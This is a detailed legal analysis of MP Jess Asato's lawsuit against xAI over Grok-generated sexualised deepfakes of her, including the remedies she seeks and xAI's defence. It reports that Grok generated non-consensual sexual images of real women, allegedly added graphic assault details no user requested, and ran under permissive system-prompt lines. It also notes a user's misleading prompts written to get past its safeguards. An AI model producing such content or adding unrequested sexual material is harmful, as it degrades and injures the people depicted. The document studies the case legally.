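# Jess Asato's lawsuit against xAI over Grok images: the claims, the defence and the court order sought

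## The images, the parties and the state of the case

In June 2026 Jess Asato, the Labour member of Parliament for Lowestoft, sued xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, in the High Court in London. People had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce fake sexualised images of her in January. Her claim rests on privacy and data protection law. She wants damages, a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, and a court order requiring it to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. xAI denies liability. She was still seeking the order as of 20 November 2026, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

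Asato's claim is against Grok's developer, xAI, although other people typed the requests that produced the images. The London law firm Slaughter and May (2026) described the case as what is believed to be the first English claim over non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Deepfakes are realistic fake pictures or videos of a real person made with AI. Much of the argument depends on what users asked for, what Grok added, and which images were taken down.

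### Grok on X, and the restrictions of January 2026

Grok answers questions and makes pictures. Many people use it on X, formerly Twitter, where users can tag @grok in a public post and get a public reply. An image feature arrived there in December 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato’s Grok case* (2026), and users needed only a single request to have Grok undress a woman in a photograph or put her in a bikini.

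Most accounts of the episode repeat an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 270,000 a day. Some 23,000 of the images depicted children. The period ran from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, according to a joint statement by campaigners that the End Violence Against Women Coalition (EVAW) published in support of Asato.

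Robinson (2026) points out in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* that the researchers worked from a sample and did not assess consent. The campaigners nonetheless call all three million images non-consensual in their statement, which the estimate cannot support. The 11 days also ended before the first known images of Asato appeared. The estimate is therefore evidence of how widely people were using Grok in this way, and of what xAI could have noticed by the second week of January, but not of what any particular user did to her.

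xAI tightened access in steps. From around 9 January, on Asato's account, it moved a "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription. X at first limited image editing only for some free users, according to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, which cited a remark in The Atlantic that X seemed to be marketing such images as a paid extra. On 14 January X's safety account announced limits on editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, and this time the block covered paying users as well. It did not extend to Grok's own app or website.

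xAI also attached a condition. It said that it had blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", so the reach of the block depended on the company's reading of local law. Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users warned that the subjects had not consented. Computer Weekly cites an NBC report from April to the same effect. These findings help to explain why Asato did not treat the January announcements as the end of the matter.

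### The images of Asato

On 6 January, at the height of the wave of requests, Asato posted that using AI to strip women without their consent was "sexual assault designed to degrade and humiliate". Users began asking Grok for images of her around 11 January, according to *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), a summary of her court filing by the legal news service JURIST. On 12 January she posted that she had not consented and that the abuse must stop. The images began after the first restriction and before the broader one, which suggests that charging for the feature was a weak safeguard.

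The reports describe two kinds of material. One is a set of still images showing Asato in a bikini. The Standard's *UK MP sues Musk's xAI over fake sexualised images* quotes her telling Parliament the same month that this was "much less than many victims have suffered". The other is a video, made from one of her television interviews, that shows her being drugged and prepared for a sexual assault. Her filing alleges that it contains details no user had requested. If she can prove that, xAI will find it harder to blame its users for all of the content.

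Users later reshared and discussed the images and made more, according to Engadget's *A British MP is suing to see if xAI is legally responsible* (2026), which drew on reporting by the Financial Times.

It is unclear what happened to the images afterwards, because the two sides' statements conflict if taken literally. When the claim began, Ravi Naik, legal director of AWO, the law firm acting for Asato, said the firm had already secured the removal of the offending images, according to Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* (2026). But in October xAI's lawyers wrote that the company had removed the images that breached its terms, including the video, and had allowed others to remain available.

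They probably refer to different sets of images. xAI sorted the material by its own terms of use, under which some pictures of Asato could stay up. Naik may have meant the images that AWO had complained about by June, or the worst of them. Resharing also makes the images harder to count, because taking down one post doesn't remove copies in others.

Other people have reported similar experiences. AWO set up a takedown service in June for people whose images Grok users had manipulated. Lucie Audibert, a solicitor at the firm, told Computer Weekly in July that much of the content these people reported directly to X either stayed up or took "ages" to come down. She said lawyers' letters worked better, but it often took several rounds of correspondence to get everything removed. Audibert represents a claimant against the company and has an interest in saying so. But by xAI's own account, some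 manipulated images of Asato stayed online because the company decided that they could, which is the point that matters most for the lawsuit.

### The defendant and its three names

Asato's filing names one defendant, X.AI LLC. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a California federal court in an unrelated trade secrets dispute with an individual, describes the company as a Nevada limited liability company. The defendant is therefore American, while the claimant is British and the court is in London.

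The company's ownership and name have changed since then. In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI. Musk said in May that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and would become SpaceXAI (China Daily, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). The business took the SpaceXAI name on 6 July.

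The third name followed President Trump's order of 29 September, which told US federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, reports that Musk announced the change on 4 October but did not say when it would take effect. In the company's answer to Asato, dated 29 October, its lawyers wrote on behalf of SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI).

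xAI seems to have changed its name, although Musk's talk of dissolving the company might suggest that it had ceased to exist a month before Asato sued. SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC answered her claim in October. In November the state of Oregon sued the same company and a sister company, SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. Robinson identifies the two as the former xAI companies behind Grok. The three names refer to one defendant, and xAI remains the most familiar.

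The platform X belongs to X Corp., and Oregon's complaint alleges that SpaceX indirectly owns both X Corp. and the former xAI companies. A Dutch summons of February 2026, by the organisation Offlimits (2026), lists X Corp. and an Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, as separate legal entities. Asato has sued xAI, which built and instructed the model, and her filing names neither of the companies that run X, where the pictures appeared. She also says that xAI itself published the pictures from an account it controls, so suing xAI does not limit her to complaints about design.

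### From claim to defence

Asato filed her claim on Wednesday 3 June, according to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company over fake Grok* (2026). The claim, number KB-2026-002373, is in the Media and Communications List, the part of the High Court's King's Bench Division that handles privacy and defamation cases. Her barrister is Marie Demetriou KC.

Ofcom, the media regulator, had been investigating X under the Online Safety Act since January, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had opened its own inquiry. But Audibert told Computer Weekly that the Act gives no right of redress to people harmed by a breach. Asato had a practical reason to sue, because a fine from Ofcom would bring her neither compensation nor a ruling on her own case.

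An English claim can begin with a short form, and the detail can follow later in the particulars of claim, which set out the facts the claimant alleges, her legal grounds and the remedies she wants. Slaughter and May noted in June that outsiders could not see the claim documents, and reporters relied on statements from Asato and AWO. Asato's lawyers published the particulars on 28 July, according to AInauten's news digest *Labour MP suing Elon Musk’s xAI says chatbot added own fake abusive*.

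The particulars describe xAI as the controller, both for the way it designed, trained and instructed Grok and for the images it published. In data protection law, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and therefore carries the main legal duties.

xAI had filed no answer by then. Its defence, the formal document in which a defendant responds to the particulars, bears the date 29 October, and Reuters reported on it three weeks later. In brief, the company says that the images it left up were plainly fake and so not private, that users determined the content of their own prompts, and that Asato is not entitled to the order she wants. She replied in a statement on 19 November that the company "wants to have it both ways".

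### Whether Asato has made a separate request for an order

Several reports from late July read as though Asato had just taken a new step. JURIST wrote that she had "filed a request for a court order", and The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (2026) said the request "builds on" her June claim. PYMNTS's *UK Lawsuit Against xAI Highlights Growing Pressure Over AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026) went further, citing Reuters as reporting that she had amended her legal action.

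An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A court can grant a final injunction after deciding the case in the claimant's favour. An interim injunction binds the defendant while the case is still running, and the claimant normally has to make a separate application for it, with its own evidence. If Asato had applied for an interim injunction in July, a judge might have ruled on Grok's safeguards within weeks or months, well before any trial.

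The evidence suggests that Asato sought the order from the start rather than adding it later. Claims Journal's *British Lawmaker Sues Musk’s xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (2026), a Reuters report of 4 June, lists among the remedies an order requiring xAI "to stop all further illegality". Slaughter and May, writing the same month, understood this to include measures to prevent a recurrence. The July Reuters report carried by GDN Online says that court filings show Asato seeking the order, but mentions neither an amendment nor an application. MLex's *UK lawmaker Asato seeks court order to stop xAI’s Grok generating deepfakes* (2026) refers to "new court filings", but these could be the particulars of claim, which her lawyers published the same day.

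In July, the broad demand made in June became a more specific request that xAI "implement effective and permanent technical measures". According to JURIST's summary, the legal basis for this request is section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets a court order a data controller to take specific steps. The "request" of 28 July was therefore very likely a passage in the particulars of claim, and PYMNTS seems to have misread its source.

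The Next Web reported in July that the court had set no hearing date, and Reuters's November report mentions neither a hearing nor an interim order. If there has been neither, nothing in the London proceedings yet obliges xAI to change how Grok works, and any order will have to wait until Asato wins on liability.

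## What Asato alleges and what she asks the court to order

To win on liability, Asato has to connect the images to xAI's decisions, because other people typed the requests. On 3 January, about a week before users targeted Asato, Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) quotes this warning and responds that Grok produced such content easily because of how xAI had designed it from the beginning.

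When she filed the claim, Asato said Grok's ability to undress people "is not an accident, nor misuse, it is a design choice", according to Computer Weekly. She alleges that xAI gave Grok permissive instructions, weakened its filters and sold access to a "spicy mode". She says Grok then added sexual details of its own and published the results from an account that xAI controls.

### Grok's instructions

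Asato's lawyers rely on three lines from Grok's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which apply to every user's request. One told Grok that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content", according to GDN Online, and another that there were no restrictions on "fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes". The third, in JURIST's summary, told it to "assume good intent". Asato alleges that these instructions led Grok to carry out requests that other chatbots would have refused.

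The model reads these lines together with the user's prompt. The first two take away a reason to refuse a sexual or degrading request, and the third discourages the model from treating the user as suspect. None of them mentions whether the person in the picture has agreed.

xAI can hardly dispute the wording, because it published the instructions itself. They were on its public page on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and xAI had last updated them two months before the scandal, according to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*. They also ranked as Grok's highest priority, above anything a user might say.

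The lines help Asato less when read in context. The phrase "assume good intent" comes from guidance on child safety, where xAI told the model not to assume that a word like "girl" meant a child. xAI does not seem to have written it with adults' consent in mind. The line about dark or violent themes covers only "fictional" content, and Asato is a real person. Musk drew a similar distinction when he said that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of "imaginary adult humans", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI could therefore argue that the video of Asato fell outside what it had permitted. But the broadest of the three lines, on adult and offensive content, is not limited to fiction as quoted. And if xAI did mean to treat real people differently, Asato can ask what it did to make Grok do so.

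But Grok's prompt also included an instruction not to help anyone who was "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity", and Asato's own lawyers cite that line. In a safety framework dated 31 December 2025, days before the images of Asato appeared, xAI (2025) said that under its "basic refusal policy" it trained and instructed its public models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes posing a risk of severe harm to others. The June 2026 version extends the policy to "criminal or dual-use activity" (xAI, 2026).

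These passages show that xAI did not tell Grok to do whatever users wanted, but they are weak evidence that it had guarded against this abuse. The framework deals mainly with weapons of mass destruction and large-scale violence. The ban in the prompt applies only when a user is "clearly" attempting a crime, and a model that assumes good intent will seldom reach that conclusion. Creating a non-consensual intimate image became an offence only in February, after the first images of Asato, so a rule against helping criminals was a poor substitute for a rule about consent.

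xAI has also used different instructions in different products, which makes Asato's case harder. The sentence about "no restrictions" appears in a version for outside developers who build on Grok, while the company's own apps had longer and more qualified guidelines. At least one published version includes an instruction to interpret ambiguous requests non-sexually. Asato will need to prove which instructions applied to the @grok account in January.

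The instructions may also explain less than her lawyers suggest. An assumption of good intent cannot account for what Reuters found in February, because users had told Grok outright that the subjects did not consent. The failure probably also came from how xAI had trained the model, or from the lack of a separate check on its output.

### Filters and "spicy mode"

Such a check, usually called a filter, screens a request before the model acts on it or a picture before the user sees it. It can block material the model would have let through. Asato alleges that xAI weakened filters it had used earlier. The reports of her claim don't say which filters or when.

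Some circumstantial evidence supports this. According to a CNN report cited by Computer Weekly, Musk asked staff in 2025 to loosen Grok's restrictions because he was "unhappy about over-censoring", and three members of the safety team left soon afterwards. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says in a wrongful termination lawsuit that he repeatedly complained that the company neglected safety, particularly in Grok. He left in September 2025, three months before the image feature arrived on X. His evidence could show that xAI had heard general warnings, but it is unlikely to settle what happened to the image filters. It is also untested and comes from someone suing the company.

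Plaintiffs in a US class action go further than Asato. They accuse xAI of failing to filter requests in any way that would have prevented sexualised deepfakes, CyberScoop reports. Asato's narrower allegation might serve her better if she can prove it, because a company that once had a working filter and loosened it cannot easily say that the safeguard was impossible or that it had not foreseen the risk.

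She does not yet have the documents to prove it. Audibert told Computer Weekly that her side has "very limited information" about how Grok works, because AI companies disclose so little. If the case continues, xAI will normally have to hand over relevant documents during disclosure, a stage of English litigation, and what they contain about the filters may matter more than anything now public.

The allegation about spicy mode concerns what xAI chose to sell. According to CyberScoop's account of the class action, a user could click on a photograph, choose the "spicy" option and generate provocative content, including sexualised deepfakes. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* lists "unhinged" and "sexy" among Grok's other modes, and says that xAI describes Grok as willing to answer "almost any question". Asato can cite all this as evidence that xAI promoted Grok as permissive, and the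 paywall of 9 January as evidence that xAI already knew of the problem and kept offering the feature. However, no report connects spicy mode to a particular image of her, so the mode is better evidence of what xAI knew and wanted than of what caused the images.

### Details that no user requested

The most damaging allegation against xAI is that Grok added material of its own. According to JURIST, the filing describes elements of the assault video that no user had asked for, such as the pulling up of her clothing. Claims Journal quotes a November statement in which Asato said xAI now admits that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details", though this is her description of the company's defence.

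Image generators commonly rewrite requests in this way. A user types a few words, a language model expands them into a fuller description, and the image model works from the longer text. If Grok did this with requests about Asato, xAI's software wrote part of the description that produced the video. Users on X make their requests in public posts, so her lawyers may be able to compare a request with its result and identify what Grok added.

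xAI had reason to know about this before January. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who studies image-based sexual abuse, criticised Grok in 2025 over a sexual deepfake video of the singer Taylor Swift. The Verge had reported that Grok made it without any request for nudity. McGlynn called the pattern "misogyny by design" and said that platforms like X had made "a deliberate choice" not to prevent it, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts. She was talking about somebody else's case, and a court would decide for itself what xAI intended. But the episode is useful to Asato as evidence of notice: five months before users turned to her, the press had described Grok adding sexual content that nobody had requested.

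The last design allegation concerns publication. When Grok replies publicly on X, it creates and posts the image in one step, whereas someone using ordinary editing software gets a file and then decides whether to post it. If xAI controls the @grok account, as Asato says, the company both produced the images and disclosed them publicly.

### Two legal grounds

Asato relies on two wrongs. One is misuse of private information, the English civil wrong of using or disclosing, without sufficient justification, information in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Computer Weekly likens it to negligence, which is misleading because Asato does not have to prove that xAI was careless. Audibert expects the main dispute to be whether a deepfake is an image of the victim at all. She says it is, and that a picture made to look exactly like a woman in order to degrade her misuses her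 private information.

The other ground is breach of the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law, and the Data Protection Act 2018. For this claim, the information must be personal data, which broadly means information relating to an identifiable person, but it need not be private. xAI must also be the controller of that data.

Asato has good reason to plead both privacy and data protection claims. The privacy claim best fits the published images. Data protection law also covers the earlier stages, when xAI collected pictures, trained the model and wrote its instructions, so it suits a complaint about design. The data protection claim could also survive if the court found that an obviously fake picture isn't private. Slaughter and May point out that English courts have yet to apply either ground to the output of generative AI, so neither is certain to succeed.

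### The five articles of the UK GDPR

JURIST lists five articles that Asato says xAI breached, without matching each one to a particular act. Her factual allegations fit some of these articles much better than others.

Under the general principles in Article 5, a controller must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, collect them for specified purposes, use no more than it needs, keep them accurate and secure, and be able to show that it has done so. AWO emphasises the first principle. Turning a photograph of a politician into a sexual image without her knowledge, in order to humiliate her, is hard to call fair. The accuracy principle might also apply to a fake picture, although xAI could reply that a picture nobody believes misstates nothing.

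Article 6 requires a lawful basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one, and Asato had publicly refused it by 12 January. xAI's most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use data for its own or someone else's purposes unless the person's interests and rights outweigh them. xAI might well pass that test for an ordinary news photograph in its training data, but it would have far more trouble passing it for the assault video.

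Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data, including data on health, political opinions and sex life, unless a specific exception applies. The sexual images are the obvious candidates for this protection. Users also had Grok show Asato with a swastika or a hammer and sickle, and pregnant in a kitchen, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). These pictures touch on politics and health. This claim looks like the weakest of the five because all the images are invented. They reveal nothing true about her opinions, her body or her sex life, so Asato will have to persuade the court that false information about a sensitive subject deserves the same protection as true information.

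Under Article 21, a person can object to the use of their data when the controller relies on legitimate interests. The controller must then stop, unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. The article seems to suit Asato well because it lets an individual object to future use of their data, and she wants Grok to stop making pictures of her. The parties could dispute when she objected. She addressed her post of 12 January to the public, so xAI might say that it received no proper objection until her lawyers wrote.

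The design case rests mainly on Article 25, which requires "data protection by design and by default". A controller must build appropriate technical and organisational safeguards into a system, both when it plans the processing and while it carries it out, taking account of the available technology, the cost and the risk to people. The allegations about prompts, filters and modes each amount to a claim that xAI did not do this.

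Competitors' practices are relevant to that question because they show which safeguards were available. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that ChatGPT and Gemini, the rival chatbots from OpenAI and Google, do not let users generate images resembling real people, though it concedes there are loopholes. This description probably overstates how strict they are, but Asato needs only to show that similar companies refused this kind of request without undue burden.

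Article 25 also requires a controller to ensure that personal data do not, by default, become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. The reports of her case do not mention this rule. If altered pictures of a woman count as her personal data, an account that automatically posts them for anyone to see is hard to reconcile with it.

### The declaration and the money

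Asato asks the court for a declaration, a formal ruling that xAI acted unlawfully. This would not by itself require the company to pay or change anything, but it would settle the question publicly, which matters because she says she is suing for accountability.

She also claims compensation under Article 82 of the UK GDPR. The article covers material damage, such as financial loss, and non-material damage, which under the 2018 Act includes distress. Most of the harm Asato describes is non-material. She has to show that a breach caused the harm, and a controller escapes liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. xAI could therefore raise its argument about its users again at this stage, even if the court finds that it is a controller.

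The privacy claim allows for separate damages, and Asato is also asking for aggravated damages. These compensate for the extra hurt caused when a defendant's behaviour makes the original wrong worse, and are not meant to punish. A court would not normally award her damages twice for the same distress. None of the reports gives a figure.

The handling of complaints is one possible ground for aggravated damages. According to Tech Times UK, Asato told WIRED that she and others reported the content, that the platform repeatedly rejected their reports, and that the material came down only after a lawyer made contact. But those reports went to X, and she has not sued the companies that run it. She would have to show that xAI shared responsibility for the refusals, or rely on xAI's own conduct, such as continuing to sell spicy mode.

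### What the order would cover

Asato also wants the court to order xAI to delete every copy of the images, including those it has chosen to leave up. The order could not remove copies that strangers have saved on their own devices. Finally, she wants a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act. *UK MP asks court to block Grok from generating sexualised deepfake images*, by The Law Platform, calls this an injunction, but Naik described an order that would bring Grok's systems "into compliance" if xAI would not do it voluntarily, which fits section 167 better.

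The reports disagree about which pictures Grok would have to stop making.

| Report | Images that Grok could no longer make | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Claims Journal, June | Not specified | An end to "all further illegality" |
| GDN Online, July | "Non-consensual sexualised images of her" at the start, "manipulated images of her" later on | None |
| MLex, July | Sexualised deepfakes of her at the start, "manipulated images of her" later on | None |
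| The Law Platform | Non-consensual sexualised images of her | None |
| JURIST, July | Sexualised images at the start, any images of her later on | Deletion of every copy; no training on her data |
| Tech Times UK, October | Any images of her | Deletion of every copy; no training on her data |
| Claims Journal, November | Manipulated images of her | None |

The reports quote the filing's words "implement effective and permanent technical measures" but paraphrase the rest, so the exact scope of the order sought remains unsettled in public. The broader versions, which don't limit the order to sexualised images, are more likely to be right. The narrower wording tends to appear in headlines and opening sentences, where reporters explain the dispute, and the same reports drop the word "sexualised" when they describe what the filing requests. The Next Web, which drew on Reuters, does the same.

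"Manipulated images of her" and "images of her" mean almost the same thing here, because any picture of Asato that Grok generates or alters is artificial. The phrases would differ only if Grok reproduced a real photograph unchanged, which she is not complaining about.

Whether the order covers only sexualised images matters much more. An order limited to those would still allow Grok to make the picture with the swastika and perhaps the one in the kitchen. Asato objects to these too, and told WIRED "It's the lack of consent," noting that much of the material did not show her nude. A ban on every manipulated image would cover them, but it would also stop Grok from making an ordinary political cartoon of a serving MP. It is also unclear whether she could permit a picture she wanted, because some versions of the order include the word "non-consensual" and others don't.

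Only JURIST and Tech Times UK mention training. Their version is plausible because both also report the request for deletion, which the shorter accounts omit, so they seem to have summarised more of the filing. A ban on training would not be enough by itself, because a model that was not trained on images of Asato could still alter a picture that somebody supplied or that it found online. The assault video began as a real television interview, and Asato says that Grok pulled images from across the internet.

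Every version of the order would protect only Asato. Slaughter and May noted in June that there were signs of similar claims to come, and Audibert said in July that AWO's takedown service had received a "substantial number" of inquiries. The people who contacted the service wanted images removed, and the reports do not name any of them as a claimant alongside Asato. They would have to sue to get similar protection, unless xAI complied with Asato's order by changing how Grok treats pictures of everyone.

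## How the company defends itself

xAI's defence, dated 29 October, denies that the company breached Asato's privacy or her data protection rights. The Reuters report in Claims Journal describes four arguments. Sensible viewers would recognise the images still online as fiction. xAI removed the images that broke its terms. Users decided what to ask Grok for. And Asato is not entitled to the order she wants.

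The company has taken similar positions in two American cases, one against a Grok user and one against the state of Minnesota. Those cases help show how it might develop its arguments in London and where those arguments could cause it trouble.

### Images that nobody would believe

The first question in a privacy claim is whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning that a reasonable person in her position would expect the information to be kept private. xAI's lawyers say that Asato had no such expectation because "reasonable and sensible persons" would understand the remaining images to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible".

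The strongest version of the argument is that privacy law protects facts about a person's life, and an obviously invented picture reveals none. Someone who sees a picture of an MP with a swastika learns that a user dislikes her, but nothing about her body or private conduct. The setting also helps xAI because users made their requests in public and an account named after a chatbot replied. Many viewers could therefore see where a picture came from, at least until somebody copied it elsewhere. Whether English law protects only believable pictures is a separate question.

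The passage that Reuters quotes is about the images xAI left online, not the assault video, which the company took down. xAI may well argue that the video was obviously fake too, since Reuters summarises the argument more broadly as covering all "obviously fictitious" AI content. But "implausible" is an odd word for a video made from a real television interview, so the argument is probably weakest for the item that harmed Asato most.

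### Takedowns and users' prompts

Because of the removals, xAI can say that it dealt with the worst material and that the parties are now arguing about milder pictures. A court might consider this when assessing damages or deciding whether Asato still needs an order. It is a weak defence to the original publication, because people could watch the video before it came down.

xAI's terms prohibit "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering people's likenesses to show them "in an intimate or sexual context", according to a complaint that the company filed in Texas in July, which Techdirt quotes in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. If the bikini pictures of Asato are among those still online, xAI must think that they fall outside this wording, or that different terms applied in January. The terms also forbid using Grok to violate a person's privacy, so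 when xAI decided that a picture complied, it also decided that the picture did not violate her privacy, which is the question now before the court.

On data protection, the company says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". This looks like an argument that xAI was not the controller. The company could argue that users chose to target Asato, chose what to do to her and had their own reasons, while it ran the same system for everyone and had no purpose of its own concerning her. Whether this argument succeeds depends on the legal test for a controller.

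But the sentence describes only what users typed. xAI could truthfully say this even if its software had rewritten every request about Asato before producing a picture.

Reuters does not report xAI's reasons for its fourth argument, that Asato is not entitled to the order. The simplest would be that a court has nothing to put right if xAI broke no law. The company could also argue that its January restrictions have made an order unnecessary, or that a ban on every manipulated image of a politician is too broad. It made a similar argument about overbreadth in Minnesota.

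### What xAI admits

Under English court rules, a defendant must admit each allegation, deny it or require the claimant to prove it. Admissions are therefore a normal part of a defence, and the claimant does not have to prove admitted points at trial.

In her statement of 19 November, Asato said xAI had made four admissions: that it built the model, that it changed what users had asked for "to add its own graphic details", that it took pictures from around the internet, and that it posted the finished images through an account under its control. She said the company "wants to have it both ways" by also claiming to be "a neutral bystander without legal responsibility".

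The first admission is easy to confirm, because xAI publishes Grok's instructions and has gone to court in the United States to defend the product as its own. The other three depend on Asato's account of the defence.

Of the three, the claim that xAI published the images from an account it controlled is the most likely to be accurate. The lawyers wrote that xAI itself had removed some images and allowed others to remain, which suggests that it had some power over what the account displayed. But they might have been describing steps that the separate company running X took on xAI's behalf.

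The admission about rewriting would help Asato most, but it also needs the most caution. xAI could have admitted in general terms that Grok expands short requests, while denying that it added anything sexual to requests about her. The word "graphic" may be Asato's rather than xAI's. The admission about internet images is also ambiguous, because it could refer to pictures that xAI collected for training or to photographs that Grok looked up when a user named her. Looking up photographs of her would connect the company much more closely to the particular images.

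"Neutral bystander" also seems to be Asato's own phrase, as Reuters does not quote it from the defence. A company can admit what its software did and deny that the law makes it liable without contradicting itself. Her criticism is stronger on the facts, because if xAI did rewrite the requests, find the source pictures and publish the results, users' control over their prompts explains only part of how the images came about.

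### The suit against a Grok user

On 14 July, six weeks after Asato sued, xAI filed a 12-page complaint against Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, says that no AI company seems to have sued one of its users before over its own system's output. xAI wants damages and a permanent court order against Harwood, who also faces criminal charges. The case is in federal court in Texas, before Judge Reed O'Connor.

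In its complaint against Harwood, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and accuses him of having "designed misleading prompts" to get past its safeguards, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). xAI makes the same argument about prompts, less fully, in its London defence. In both cases it focuses on the user's choices and says little about the choices it made itself.

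The comparison is less helpful to xAI on the facts. xAI says Harwood deceived a system that would otherwise have refused him. The users who targeted Asato may not have needed to deceive Grok, given how readily it carried out plain requests of this kind in January. A court could accept xAI's whole account of Harwood and still find Grok's design at fault in Asato's case.

xAI also relies on an indemnity in its terms of service, a promise by users to cover the company's losses. The clause extends to legal costs and to claims by third parties, including claims for violation of privacy, that arise from a user's "Outputs". On this basis xAI wants Harwood to pay if his alleged victims sue it.

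An indemnity of this kind affects only whether xAI can recover money from somebody else, not what it might owe Asato, who is suing as the subject of the images and not as a customer. The clause suggests xAI foresaw that people might bring privacy claims against it over what Grok produces. English procedure would allow the company to bring the users who targeted her into the case and claim an indemnity from them, but Reuters does not mention any such step. The company would recover little that way. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible litigation losses, including those from claims over Grok, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), and few individual users could cover more than a tiny part of that.

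The Texas complaint is also awkward for xAI because in it the company treats AI-generated sexual images as capable of violating someone's privacy. It says that Harwood made sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and that this broke the rule against using Grok to violate a person's privacy. xAI can reconcile this with its London defence by saying that Harwood's images were realistic and the remaining pictures of Asato are not, or that a contract can forbid more than English privacy law does, but neither answer works well for the assault video.

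To show that it takes abuse seriously, xAI told the Texas court that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. The reports concern suspected abuse of children, so they are not evidence of how well the company handled complaints from adults like Asato. Techdirt describes a lawsuit in which a young woman alleges that xAI reported only the original photograph of her and did not respond when police asked for the images Grok had made from it.

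Techdirt has long argued that users, rather than platforms, should be liable for what users do online, but it criticised the Harwood complaint for leaving out the company's own part in building and promoting the feature. No court appears to have ruled yet on the indemnity or on the description of Grok as a neutral tool.

### The challenge to Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids companies to let users "nudify" an identifiable person, which means generating an intimate body part that the original picture did not show. The law applies only if the result is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that the body part belongs to that person. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue.

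xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. It argues that the law breaches the First Amendment, the guarantee of free speech in the US Constitution, and calls it an overbroad ban on "the tools of visual expression", TechSpot reports. By its calculation, a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion.

Much of the challenge concerns the scope of the state's ban. According to Fortune (2026), xAI says in the complaint that the definition of an intimate part covers areas of the body that people routinely show in public. The company argues that the ban could therefore apply to shirtless men, harmless pictures of people in swimwear, and satire. According to Gizmodo, its example is an AI-generated picture of two well-known American politicians as sumo wrestlers.

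Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* that some free-speech groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, also thought parts of the ban's wording went too far, and that the US Justice Department backed xAI. The overbreadth objection is therefore more than a company's excuse. It also suggests that xAI may see the pictures of Asato in a bikini as harmless because they show swimwear, but Asato responds that she never agreed to any of them.

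The first rulings went against xAI, mostly because it had waited nearly three months to sue after the law was signed. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July, writing in the *Order* (2026) that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". On 4 September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the case. Frank found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" in the state's favour, but left the First Amendment question for later.

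xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and this time it succeeded. On 2 October a federal appeals court halted the ban while the company pursues its challenge, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny notes in *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have thought that the free-speech argument had some merit, but the order is poor evidence of that. The appeal appears to be still pending.

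None of this binds the High Court. English judges weigh freedom of expression against privacy but do not apply the First Amendment, and free speech is not among the four arguments that Reuters reports from the London defence.

In the Minnesota case, xAI did not dispute that the state has an interest in curbing these images, according to the September ruling. Frank also described the legislature's view that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough". Asato makes much the same objection to xAI's reliance on takedowns.

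The state's lawyers cited Asato's lawsuit as an example of the harm and argued that any free-speech interest belonged to Grok's users, not to xAI. If xAI replied that Grok's pictures were its own expression, it would struggle to argue in the High Court that users were responsible for the pictures' content. Calling Grok a tool for other people's expression avoids that problem and is consistent with what xAI says in Texas.

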